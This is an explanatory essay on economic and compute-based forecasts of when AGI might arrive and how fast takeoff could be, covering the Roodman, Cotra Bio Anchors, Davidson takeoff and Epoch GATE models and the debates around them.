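Economic theory gives a reason to expect such a pattern. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) illustrates this with an economy that produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, since every worker and machine produces twice as much. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, which raises each input from two units to six in the next generation and output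 from four units to 36. Textbook models rule out this acceleration by assuming that population and technology grow at fixed rates whatever the size of the economy.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates. They predicted, evidently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved.

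In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead modelled world output over two million years as the sum of several exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate. The fastest curve starts so small that it makes no visible difference for a very long time, and then overtakes the rest. In his account, the curves correspond to "growth modes" based on toolmaking, farming and industry, with an abrupt speed-up from each to the next. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier changes to estimate when another mode would take over and how fast it would grow, and suggested that the economy would then double in a matter of days. This extrapolation is very uncertain because it rests on only a few past transitions. Roodman's equation implies a gradual acceleration in the decades before an explosion, whereas in Hanson's model growth could stay steady until shortly before the change.

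### How Roodman treats chance

Roodman adds a random shock to his growth model at every instant to allow for events that a fitted curve cannot, such as plagues or early inventions. He does this with stochastic calculus, which economists also use to price financial options. The effects of a shock persist because a setback makes the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly. In one of his twenty illustrative histories, the economy explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it still has not done so by 5000 CE. The actual historical figures mostly lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations.

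When Roodman's model starts from the actual GWP of 2019, the probability that the economy never explodes is about one in 10^69, although he had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. The median year for the explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either side. That range covers only the uncertainty in the median that comes from estimating the model's parameters. It doesn't include chance events, which could make the explosion come earlier or later than the median, or the possibility that the equation is wrong.

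Roodman also reports evidence that his model is wrong, or at least incomplete. When he fitted it only to earlier data, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The industrial revolution was therefore a sharper break than the model predicted. Since 1990, output has been well below the predicted median. The median predicted year of explosion has also moved, from 2031 using data up to 2000 to 2047 using data up to 2019.

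### Old data and the missing link

The figures for ancient times are mostly conjecture. The value for 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by 400 dollars each, a rough allowance for bare subsistence. Changing these early figures has little effect on the result. When Roodman cut them, the oldest by almost two thirds, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he raised them by a similar factor, it moved to 2043. The handling of recent data makes more difference. In a longer series that begins a million years ago, using annual figures after 1950 gives 2060, while one figure per decade gives 2041.

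A more serious objection concerns population. For most of history, extra output fed more people, whose ideas raised output again. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth (growth in GWP of more than 30 per cent a year) argues that this loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Capital and technology could still accumulate, but they could not keep growth accelerating without a growing supply of labour. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* concludes that there is no paradox to explain, since models of early growth normally stop working at some point.

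Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain. If population drives growth in ideas, income per person in the United States should have grown more slowly as population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, but it kept growing at about 1.7 per cent a year. He doubts that a century or two of steady growth rules out another acceleration.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* shows that the two positions are compatible. If ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population produces steady economic growth, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. The same models predict acceleration whenever more output leads to more people. AI that could do people's work would restore that link, because an economy could then use its output to buy more workers. On this reading, twelve thousand years of data provide some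 evidence of what would happen after such AI arrived but none about when it will arrive, so the date of 2047 has little meaning.

Roodman does not take the date literally either. An infinite result is a sign that the equation omits something that matters when growth is very fast, such as the time people need to adopt an invention or the supply of natural resources. In one of his simulations, growth uses up resources faster than nature replaces them, and output collapses to nothing just before it would have exploded. He concludes that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could accelerate or collapse. He regards AI as the most plausible cause of an acceleration.

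### How much weight the prior should carry

Davidson's central estimate leaves an 80 per cent chance that there will be no AGI by 2100. In Roodman's model, an economic explosion before then is almost certain. Both take an outside view, but they differ because they count different parts of history as relevant. A forecaster who takes an outside view therefore still has to make a judgement about how the world works when deciding which past cases AI resembles.

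Davidson says that his prior is of little use when better evidence is available, as it is for the release of the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date, or for the number of transistors on a chip, which has followed a steady trend for decades. The evidence about AI is useful but less decisive. The prior counts 2026 as a failure to develop AGI, the same as 1957, even though Kwa estimated that by January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and half of the tasks in AI research. A forecast should take that progress into account, but measured progress cannot simply replace the prior, because nobody knows what time horizon or score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would amount to AGI.

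Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the choice of prior can matter a lot even when the evidence is strong. Suppose that everything learned since 2020, including the fact that AGI has not arrived, is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it is otherwise. Davidson's low, central and high estimates of 1, 8 and 18 per cent then become 9, 47 and 69 per cent. If the evidence is a hundred times as likely, they become 50, 90 and 96 per cent, which still leaves 40 percentage points between the low and central estimates.

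The factor of ten or a hundred is a judgement, and forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Davidson's higher figures already reflect the growth of compute and of the research workforce, so a forecaster who starts from them should update only on what that investment has achieved. Most later modellers put their priors on inputs such as the returns to research instead of on the date. For them, a prior like Davidson's is most useful for allowing for the possibility that their equations are wrong. It should get little weight in a forecast for next year, because current systems are a much better guide over that period, and more weight in a forecast for the 2050s.

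## Models based on the computing power that human-level AI would need

Some variants of Davidson's prior use the brain as a reference point. He took the idea from an earlier model by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *Biological Anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and when someone could afford that much. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson built a second model on hers, in which AI speeds up its own development well before it can do everything people do.

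### From a brain to a training run

Cotra asks when a project could afford to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines this as a single AI whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra doesn't think AI has to arrive this way. Training one enormous model is a brute-force method, and cleverer methods might work sooner, so the estimated date is partly an upper bound.

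Cotra measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 10^23 FLOP. Her estimate for the brain relies on a study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP, the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra assumes that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain and so would need 10^16 FLOP a second.

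That is the computing power needed to run the AI. Training takes far more computation, and the blogger Scott Alexander goes through the conversion in *Biological Anchors* (2022). A neural network that uses 10^16 FLOP a second would have about 10^15 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Based on how much data past AI projects needed, training a network of that size would take about H × 10^30 FLOP. H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience, in seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. It might be a second for guessing the next word and years for running a company.

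Nobody knows which horizon is right, so Cotra uses three ranges. She adds three anchors that estimate the computing power needed for training in other ways.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from a second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
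| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, H of years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The medians are Epoch AI's and the weights are those Alexander lists; Epoch AI swaps the figures for the short and long horizons.

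Cotra gives the lifetime anchor the least weight, though it looks the most natural. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what it took to train GPT-3. If that were enough, developers should nearly have stumbled on transformative AI by 2020. Cotra raises the median estimate to 10^28 FLOP, partly for this reason and partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

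The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10^41 FLOP. The per-animal figure is for a nematode worm, because worms so outnumber other animals that the rest hardly affect the total. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in, so it is not a strict upper limit. The genome anchor assumes that researchers, like evolution, could search for a compact recipe that grows into a large brain. Alexander finds the genome anchor the strangest, because the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than a person's.

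According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, combining the anchors gives a distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Its middle is around 10^35 FLOP.

### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^35 FLOP would have cost a billion billion dollars. Cotra expects three trends to close the gap between that cost and what developers can spend.

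Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run rises from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about half a per cent of American GDP at its peak. Every two to three years, better algorithms halve the computation needed, up to a limit that Cotra sets separately for each anchor, from a hundredfold total gain for the short horizon to a hundred-thousandfold for evolution.

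The calculation below uses Cotra's inputs but is much simpler than her model. The requirement starts at 10^35 FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold, as she assumes for the medium horizon. American GDP starts at $21 trillion and grows 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
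| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^34 | 40 million times |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^33 | 350,000 times |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 10^32 | 20 times |
| 2048 | $480 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 10^32 | 10^32 | none |

Cotra calculates the probability of transformative AI by a given year as the share of her distribution of computing requirements that somebody could afford by then. The result is 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says these results were close to her overall judgement in 2020, but her own median had since moved to about 2040.

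While spending grows, algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, the shortfall shrinks tenfold in about two and a half years. Once spending reaches its ceiling and algorithms can't improve further, only cheaper chips and economic growth reduce the shortfall, and shrinking it tenfold takes seven and a half years. An error in the estimated computing requirement therefore shifts a late forecast date more than an early one.

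When Cotra announced her model in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numbers as "very much in flux". She regards the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty, and says she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her starting point for algorithmic progress was the OpenAI estimate that Davidson also used in his prior, which found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at an image recognition benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Her argument was reasonable, but algorithmic progress turned out to be several times faster than she had assumed.

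Alexander moved weight towards the lifetime anchor, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up algorithmic progress, all at once. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. This stability is only partly reassuring, because some of his changes pushed the median in opposite directions. The model also uses single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. In a review that Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this makes the forecast too confident. Cotra's published distribution covers uncertainty about how much computing power human-level AI would need, but very little of the uncertainty about the supply of computing power.

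### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an essay written as a fictional dialogue. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is almost no help in predicting when people will build AGI, because brains and computer programs use computation in different ways and we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs.

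Alexander illustrates this kind of objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The scientist observes that the Moon already does so, measures its diameter, and extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to the year when one will be as big as the Moon. The trend in ship size may be real, but it is irrelevant because spaceflight depended on the invention of rockets.

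Cotra's defenders can answer that the model already includes better methods as algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky doubts that a steady rate of improvement can represent a discovery. If algorithms halve the required computation every two and a half to three years, programmers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program that beat a champion at the board game Go, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. But *Bio Anchors*, an archive of Alexander's writing on the debate, notes that in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish a way to initialise deep networks so that they would train at all. Even 16 times the computing power would almost certainly not have been enough to match AlphaGo.

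Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's median date for AGI was too late. He thought the current approach would either succeed quickly or take until the 2050s, and in the second case the many people looking for a better approach would probably find one sooner.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it commissioned the report, argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that critics expect too much of the method. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the model useful for setting limits on AI timelines. Anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away has to explain why it would need more computation than almost all of these anchors allow, or why computation will stop getting cheaper.

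Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Cotra's announcement, defended the framework more strongly by comparing it to a climate model. A sceptic who thinks that data matter more than computation can still use it, by assigning more probability to very high requirements and changing how fast they fall. This flexibility also supports part of Yudkowsky's point. If the equations can accommodate almost any view, the forecast depends mostly on the inputs, and the brain is weak evidence about the most important of them.

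In a third reply, Alexander argued in 2026 that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared, and that researchers could still describe most improvements as a multiple of effective compute. He still thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, for the first of the two reasons. The last steps to AGI may still need a discovery that the multiple doesn't capture.

Brain comparisons narrow the date of AGI enough for a forecaster who only wants to know whether it is likelier this century than in the next few centuries, but not enough for a government deciding what to do in the next five years. Davidson ran Bio Anchors with requirements for AGI of 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP, and got 2043, 2050 and 2062. A millionfold difference in the requirement therefore shifts the date by 19 years.

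The result depends just as much on the supply of computation. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. The calculation above partly supports this, because without cheaper chips the project in 2048 would still need about 2,000 times more computation than it could afford. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is useful to know what date follows from this one.

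### Scaling laws in place of the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, also compares the computing power required with the computing power available, but it estimates the requirement from scaling laws rather than biology. These laws predict how closely a language model will imitate human text after a given amount of training. The remaining error determines how much of the model's writing a judge has to read before telling it apart from a person's.

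Suppose each word gives an ideal judge 0.01 units of evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds. The judge would then need about 460 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. If further training halved the error, the judge would need twice as many words. Under the scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, halving the error takes about 90 times as much computation.

An AI that could write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a scientist's could presumably do the reasoning in it. The computation such an AI would need is an upper bound on the computation needed to do the work, because an AI might do the work well without imitating human writing so closely. The method doesn't use comparisons with worms or genomes, but the forecaster must still decide how long the imitation has to last, much like choosing the horizon in Cotra's model. The method also assumes that a scaling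 law holds far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

### What the Full Takeoff Model adds

In both of these methods, AI has no effect on AI research until it can do everything. Davidson thought this unrealistic, since AI that can do a fifth of all work would already attract enormous investment and speed up research. His Full Takeoff Model uses Cotra's distribution of computing requirements, multiplied by ten because he forecasts a more demanding milestone. It also includes the effects of AI on investment and research before that milestone.

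He defines AGI as AI that could "readily" perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to software and working practices, and could make them within a year if they gave it priority. Takeoff, in his model, is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Both thresholds also require enough chips to run the AI in place of all the people who do those tasks now. AI at the 20 per cent threshold could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

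*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's online documentation, sets out three production functions, for goods and services, chip research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute, using the form in which the parameter ρ limits how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. Kwa's equation assumes that automating a share f of research multiplies effective labour by 1/(1 − f). In Davidson's model this is the smallest possible gain, because AI can also put far more labour into the automated tasks than people did. With his best guess of −0.5 for ρ, unlimited AI labour raises the gain to as much as 1/(1 − f)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

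Capital, such as machines and buildings, limits the gain further. Davidson's "wild guess" is that an unlimited number of AGIs with no extra capital could raise world output about sixfold and the pace of chip research a hundredfold. In software research, the corresponding limit is the computing power available for experiments.

### Once round the loop

Each step of the simulation starts by calculating the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the money spent on it times the FLOP per dollar times software efficiency. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can perform all of them. The model interpolates between these two points.

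The share of tasks that AI could automate then determines how much people invest. When it reaches about 6 per cent, or tasks worth some $3 trillion a year, the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. After that, annual growth in labour and capital for chip research rises from about 4 to 17 per cent, and annual growth in the number of software researchers rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Each year, developers also triple the share of the world's AI chips that they use for the largest training run, until that share reaches a limit.

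AI then starts to contribute to AI research, which Davidson expects it to automate sooner than the rest of the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post from January 2023, he guesses that AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks in the economy might do 40 per cent of tasks in AI research, which would speed up the research about 1.8 times. This multiplies the effect of investment, so if human effort doubles and AI also doubles effective labour, research input quadruples.

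The model then converts research input into better chips and software. From past data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. For software, the same increase in research doubles efficiency 1.25 times, and this figure is the returns to research, r. With investment by people alone, software efficiency would double every 2.2 years. With research running 1.8 times as fast, the doubling time falls to about 1.2 years, at least until better ideas become harder to find.

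Automation also makes the economy grow faster, and a larger economy can spend more on chips. If economic growth rises from 3 to 7 per cent a year, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by four percentage points. The next run is then larger for three reasons, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

In the best-guess scenario, takeoff would last about 12 years if people never used the AI for anything. Automation shortens it to about 5 years.

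### Dates and durations

The model's dates vary between sources because Davidson and Epoch AI, whose staff programmed the model, ran it in several versions.

| Version | Median year of full automation | Median takeoff, 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Online documentation | 2045 | 3.6 years |
| June 2023 report, 10,000 random draws | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| The same, with a median AGI requirement of 10^31 FLOP | 2034 | 1.7 years |
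| June 2023 report, every input at its best guess | 2044 | about 5 years |

The last row is a single run rather than a median, and the takeoff figures from random draws count only runs that reach AGI by 2100. Each version gives the year when AI could take over all cognitive work if organisations let it, not the year when it actually does.

With the same requirements, Bio Anchors gives a median of 2053, ten years later than the June 2023 report's. Earlier help from AI accounts for most of the difference, and higher spending on training accounts for some of the rest. A tenth of the report's simulations reach full automation before 2030, and more than a tenth don't reach it by 2100.

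A further option lets an AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer, which moves the best-guess date about five years earlier, to roughly 2039. The chips that could complete a run of 10^36 FLOP in four months could run about ten trillion copies of an AI that uses 10^16 FLOP a second. Davidson reasons that developers would use some of this spare computing power much earlier, by giving a weaker AI far more time for each problem.

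### The effective compute gap

Davidson's effective FLOP gap is the factor by which effective compute has to grow during takeoff, from AI that can perform 20 per cent of tasks to AI that can perform all of them. His best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

The length of takeoff is roughly this distance divided by the growth rate of effective compute. At half an order of magnitude a year, Davidson's average without automation, a gap of four orders takes eight years. His range of one to eight orders would give 2 to 16 years. Small gaps take even less time than this, because developers can cross them by moving more of the world's existing chips to one training run, without waiting for better chips or algorithms. They can do this only once, so it makes little difference to a large gap.

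When Davidson varied each input in turn, only the total requirement for AGI affected takeoff more than the gap did. The two are linked, since the gap can't be larger than the distance between present AI and AGI. If the requirement for AGI is low, the gap has to be small, and developers will still have plenty of chips to move to the largest training run. In the random draws, Davidson discarded combinations that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of research and development, which cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

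With a large gap, takeoff is slower but AGI arrives sooner, because AI starts to speed up research earlier. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20 per cent of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. If the gap is seven orders, it can do so at 10^29, several years earlier. Davidson concludes that for AGI not to arrive by 2060, the compute requirement would probably have to be high and the gap small, so that AI did little to speed up research before AGI.

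His evidence for the size of the gap is a collection of analogies that disagree with each other:

| Evidence | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Even 300 times the training of the best AI of 2023 would not reach 20% of tasks | below 9 |
| GPT-3 had 300 times the training compute of GPT-2; crossing the gap might take two more such steps | about 5 |
| People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher | 1 to 2 |
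| Some tasks may need training with a horizon of a month, others of ten seconds | above 5 |
| Automating part of a job is awkward, so partial automation may come only shortly before full automation | smaller |

Davidson's IQ estimate assumes that each 10 per cent increase in brain size adds 5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain about ten times larger and add 120 points, which he regards as enough to go from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. A network ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much computing power to train, so he puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. He admits to "extrapolating heroically" from differences between people, whose brain sizes vary by less than a factor of ten.

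This estimate also treats intelligence as a single scale on which AI overtakes one person after another. But AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it may automate the easiest fifth of tasks long before the rest. For example, most people in 1700 worked on the land, and machines may since have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks people did then, using methods that were far from able to do the rest.

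The gap can't be measured directly, because no statistic shows when AI passes 20 per cent. Sales of AI services show what customers have adopted, which lags behind what AI could readily do. Benchmarks cover only a few tasks and don't weight them by economic value. The economy also keeps creating new tasks, so a fixed list from 2020 becomes less relevant every year. The end point of the gap would also remain unknown until AGI existed.

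In Kwa's model, the slope of the automation curve represents almost the same quantity. His range for 1/v implies that going from automating 20 per cent of AI research tasks to automating 99 per cent takes between 8,000 and 80 billion times more effective compute, or about 4 to 11 orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess is at the bottom of that range, even though he is estimating the increase for the whole economy, which ought to be more varied than AI research. The two modellers work at organisations that collaborate closely, but their estimates of the input that matters most to both models can differ by several orders of magnitude, and neither has data that could settle the disagreement.

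### Where Davidson departs from his own model

Davidson adjusts the simulated distribution to produce his own forecast. He raises the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about 10 percentage points, mainly because progress might come in jumps, and makes the other takeoffs about 30 per cent longer. His median remains three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than 20 years. He finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless AGI would have needed at least 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

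The extra time allows for delays that the equations leave out. In the model, organisations use new AI at once, and people whose tasks it takes over immediately move to other useful work. As a result, world output is doubling every 2.4 years by two years before full automation, and every eight months by one year before it. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high. He expects businesses to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 per cent of tasks to using it for over 95 per cent, even if AI becomes capable of this in three. He expects much shorter delays inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for regulators or customers.

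The model also leaves out training data. Davidson suggests that investment and automation could increase the supply of data too, but he notes that high-quality data have not been doubling every one to three years as computation has. If automating the last tasks requires data that take a long time to collect, takeoff will be slower than the model predicts, however fast effective compute grows.

Another weakness is that the model does not represent decisions about how much to invest. Investment growth rates change once AI can perform more than 6 per cent of tasks, an arrangement Davidson himself calls "hacky". In GATE, a later model that inherits Davidson's general method, investors choose how much to spend. The growth rates in Davidson's model strongly affect its forecast. When John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer measurements, the predicted date of AGI moved to 2030.

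Davidson also uses the model to forecast what happens after AGI, and expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, less than a year later. By then there would be enough AI labour to increase the thinking that goes into software research more than tenfold, and he estimates that software efficiency would next double in a month or less. He thinks it more likely than not that software progress would then keep accelerating for several orders of magnitude. An r of 1.25 supports this, but it comes from what he calls a "shaky" estimate of past research spending. Progress could also slow if researchers lack computing power for experiments or have to repeat training runs that last months.

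## GATE, a model that includes the whole economy

In Davidson's model, investment in AI speeds up once AI passes a threshold that he chose. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates investment from the benefits that AI would bring. AI raises the world's output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. "Endogenous" means that a quantity comes from the model's equations instead of being assumed.

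*GATE* (2025) divides the model into three modules. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, and automated tasks raise output, which goes to consumption or further investment. Users can change the inputs on a website that Epoch AI calls the playground.

### From investment to effective compute

In GATE, effective compute C is the world's stock of AI chips, measured by the FLOP they can perform in a year, multiplied by software efficiency S. Software and hardware both improve according to Jones's equation, with money in place of research effort. For software:

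S′/S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

I is annual spending on software research, θ is a constant, and φ corresponds to β in the earlier notation. The default λ is 0.14, so doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only 10 per cent. Epoch AI got 0.14 by multiplying a λ of 0.4 for researchers, which comes from the Stockfish data, by 0.35, because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending.

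Software progress also slows as S approaches a ceiling. The paper's table of defaults puts the ceiling at 10,000 times the 2025 level, though its text gives 100,000. The lower ceiling halves the speed of progress once S has risen a hundredfold.

The stock of effective compute changes as follows:

C′ = C · (S′/S) − 0.3 · C + J · H · S

J is the value of new chips at ordinary prices, and H is the number of FLOP a year that a dollar's worth of them can perform, initially 10^18. Better hardware benefits only new chips, but better software also improves every chip already in use. The term 0.3 · C accounts for the 30 per cent of chips that fail or become obsolete each year.

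Chips cost more than their ordinary price when the world wants many at once, partly because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. With GATE's default settings, buying chips equal to 10 per cent of the world's existing stock in a year raises their average price to 1.3 times the ordinary price. The average rises to 3.8 times the ordinary price at 50 per cent and ten times at 100 per cent.

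### From effective compute to automated tasks

The world can use its effective compute to train more capable AI, which can do more kinds of task, or to run more copies of the AI it has. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, starts at 10 per cent and stays there until capability X reaches a level X₀. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of X, and reaches 100 per cent at X₁:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log X − log X₀) / (log X₁ − log X₀)

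The default for X₁ is 10^36.5 FLOP, from Cotra's biological anchors. X₀ comes to about 10^30.6 FLOP, about six orders of magnitude lower, so each tenfold increase in X between the two automates another 15 per cent of all tasks. Unlike Kwa's curve, GATE's line reaches full automation at a definite value of X.

X is the size of the largest training run, adjusted for how much computation the AI uses on each problem. An AI that uses 100 times as much computation on a problem can match one with ten times as much training. On the default settings, extra computation can make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small.

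GATE then converts the computation available for running AI into "digital workers", each able to do as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, which one of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a second. It needs 10^24 FLOP a year for the hardest task, which would take about 30 such chips running all year. The 10^28 FLOP a year available at the start could supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task or ten thousand for the hardest, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion.

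### From tasks to output

Output Y depends on capital K, such as buildings and machines, and on a combined measure of all the tasks that people and AI perform, written here as W:

Y = A · W^0.65 · K^0.35

W = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the number of workers, human and digital, on task i. A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. In GATE, ρ is always negative, so the tasks are complements, and each limits the usefulness of the others.

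Suppose an economy has three equally important tasks with one worker on each, and AI then supplies unlimited labour for one of them. With ρ at −0.5, W rises to (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times its old value. It can't rise further because each of the other tasks still has only one worker. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied how the sectors that are hardest to improve hold back the rest.

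The table below applies GATE's default ρ of −0.65 to an economy with a fixed stock of capital. Epoch AI did not do this calculation.

| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 1x |
| 10% | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 33% | 1.5x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 3.1x |
| 90% | 10x | 45x |

The middle column is the same as Amdahl's law because the exponent on W and the size of ρ are equal. The last column corresponds to GATE's default, in which people move to other tasks immediately and at no cost. Even with bottlenecks this strong, output can double when AI does a third of the work. Output then rises further as the world invests in more capital.

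Once AI can do every task, the bottleneck disappears and the economy can build workers in the same way that it builds machines.

### A planner who knows what is coming

In GATE, a single imaginary planner, rather than companies, investors and governments, divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software. The planner aims to maximise the total well-being of a typical household over the long run, with future well-being discounted by 5 per cent a year. Each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth 37 per cent as much to the household as it was before.

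The planner also knows from the start how much computation will automate which tasks, and this foresight is the main reason for the huge early investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that fully automated work could capture much of that value. Bringing full automation forward by even a year could therefore be worth tens of trillions of dollars. A real company would need to raise the money and persuade lenders that the technology will work, but the planner can fund the investment by consuming less. The rising price of chips also favours an early start, because spreading purchases over several years is cheaper than making them all in one.

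### The default forecast

Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reported that the default settings immediately put 20 per cent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported that the model invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output, and that its economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027. In the model, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and it passes 30 per cent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent of them.

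Actual investment is far smaller. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, about 0.4 per cent of world output, and planned about $725 billion for 2026. This total leaves out other companies' AI investment and includes some spending on other things, but the planner's figure for 2025 is about 60 times larger. If the four companies' spending kept growing at the planned 77 per cent a year, it would reach 24 per cent of world output in six or seven years. Until then, AI investment can grow by taking a larger share of output, so the feedback from economic growth to AI matters most in the later years of a long forecast.

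The world economy grew by about 3 per cent in 2025, close to its recent average. GATE's forecast would require growth to rise more than sevenfold in 2027.

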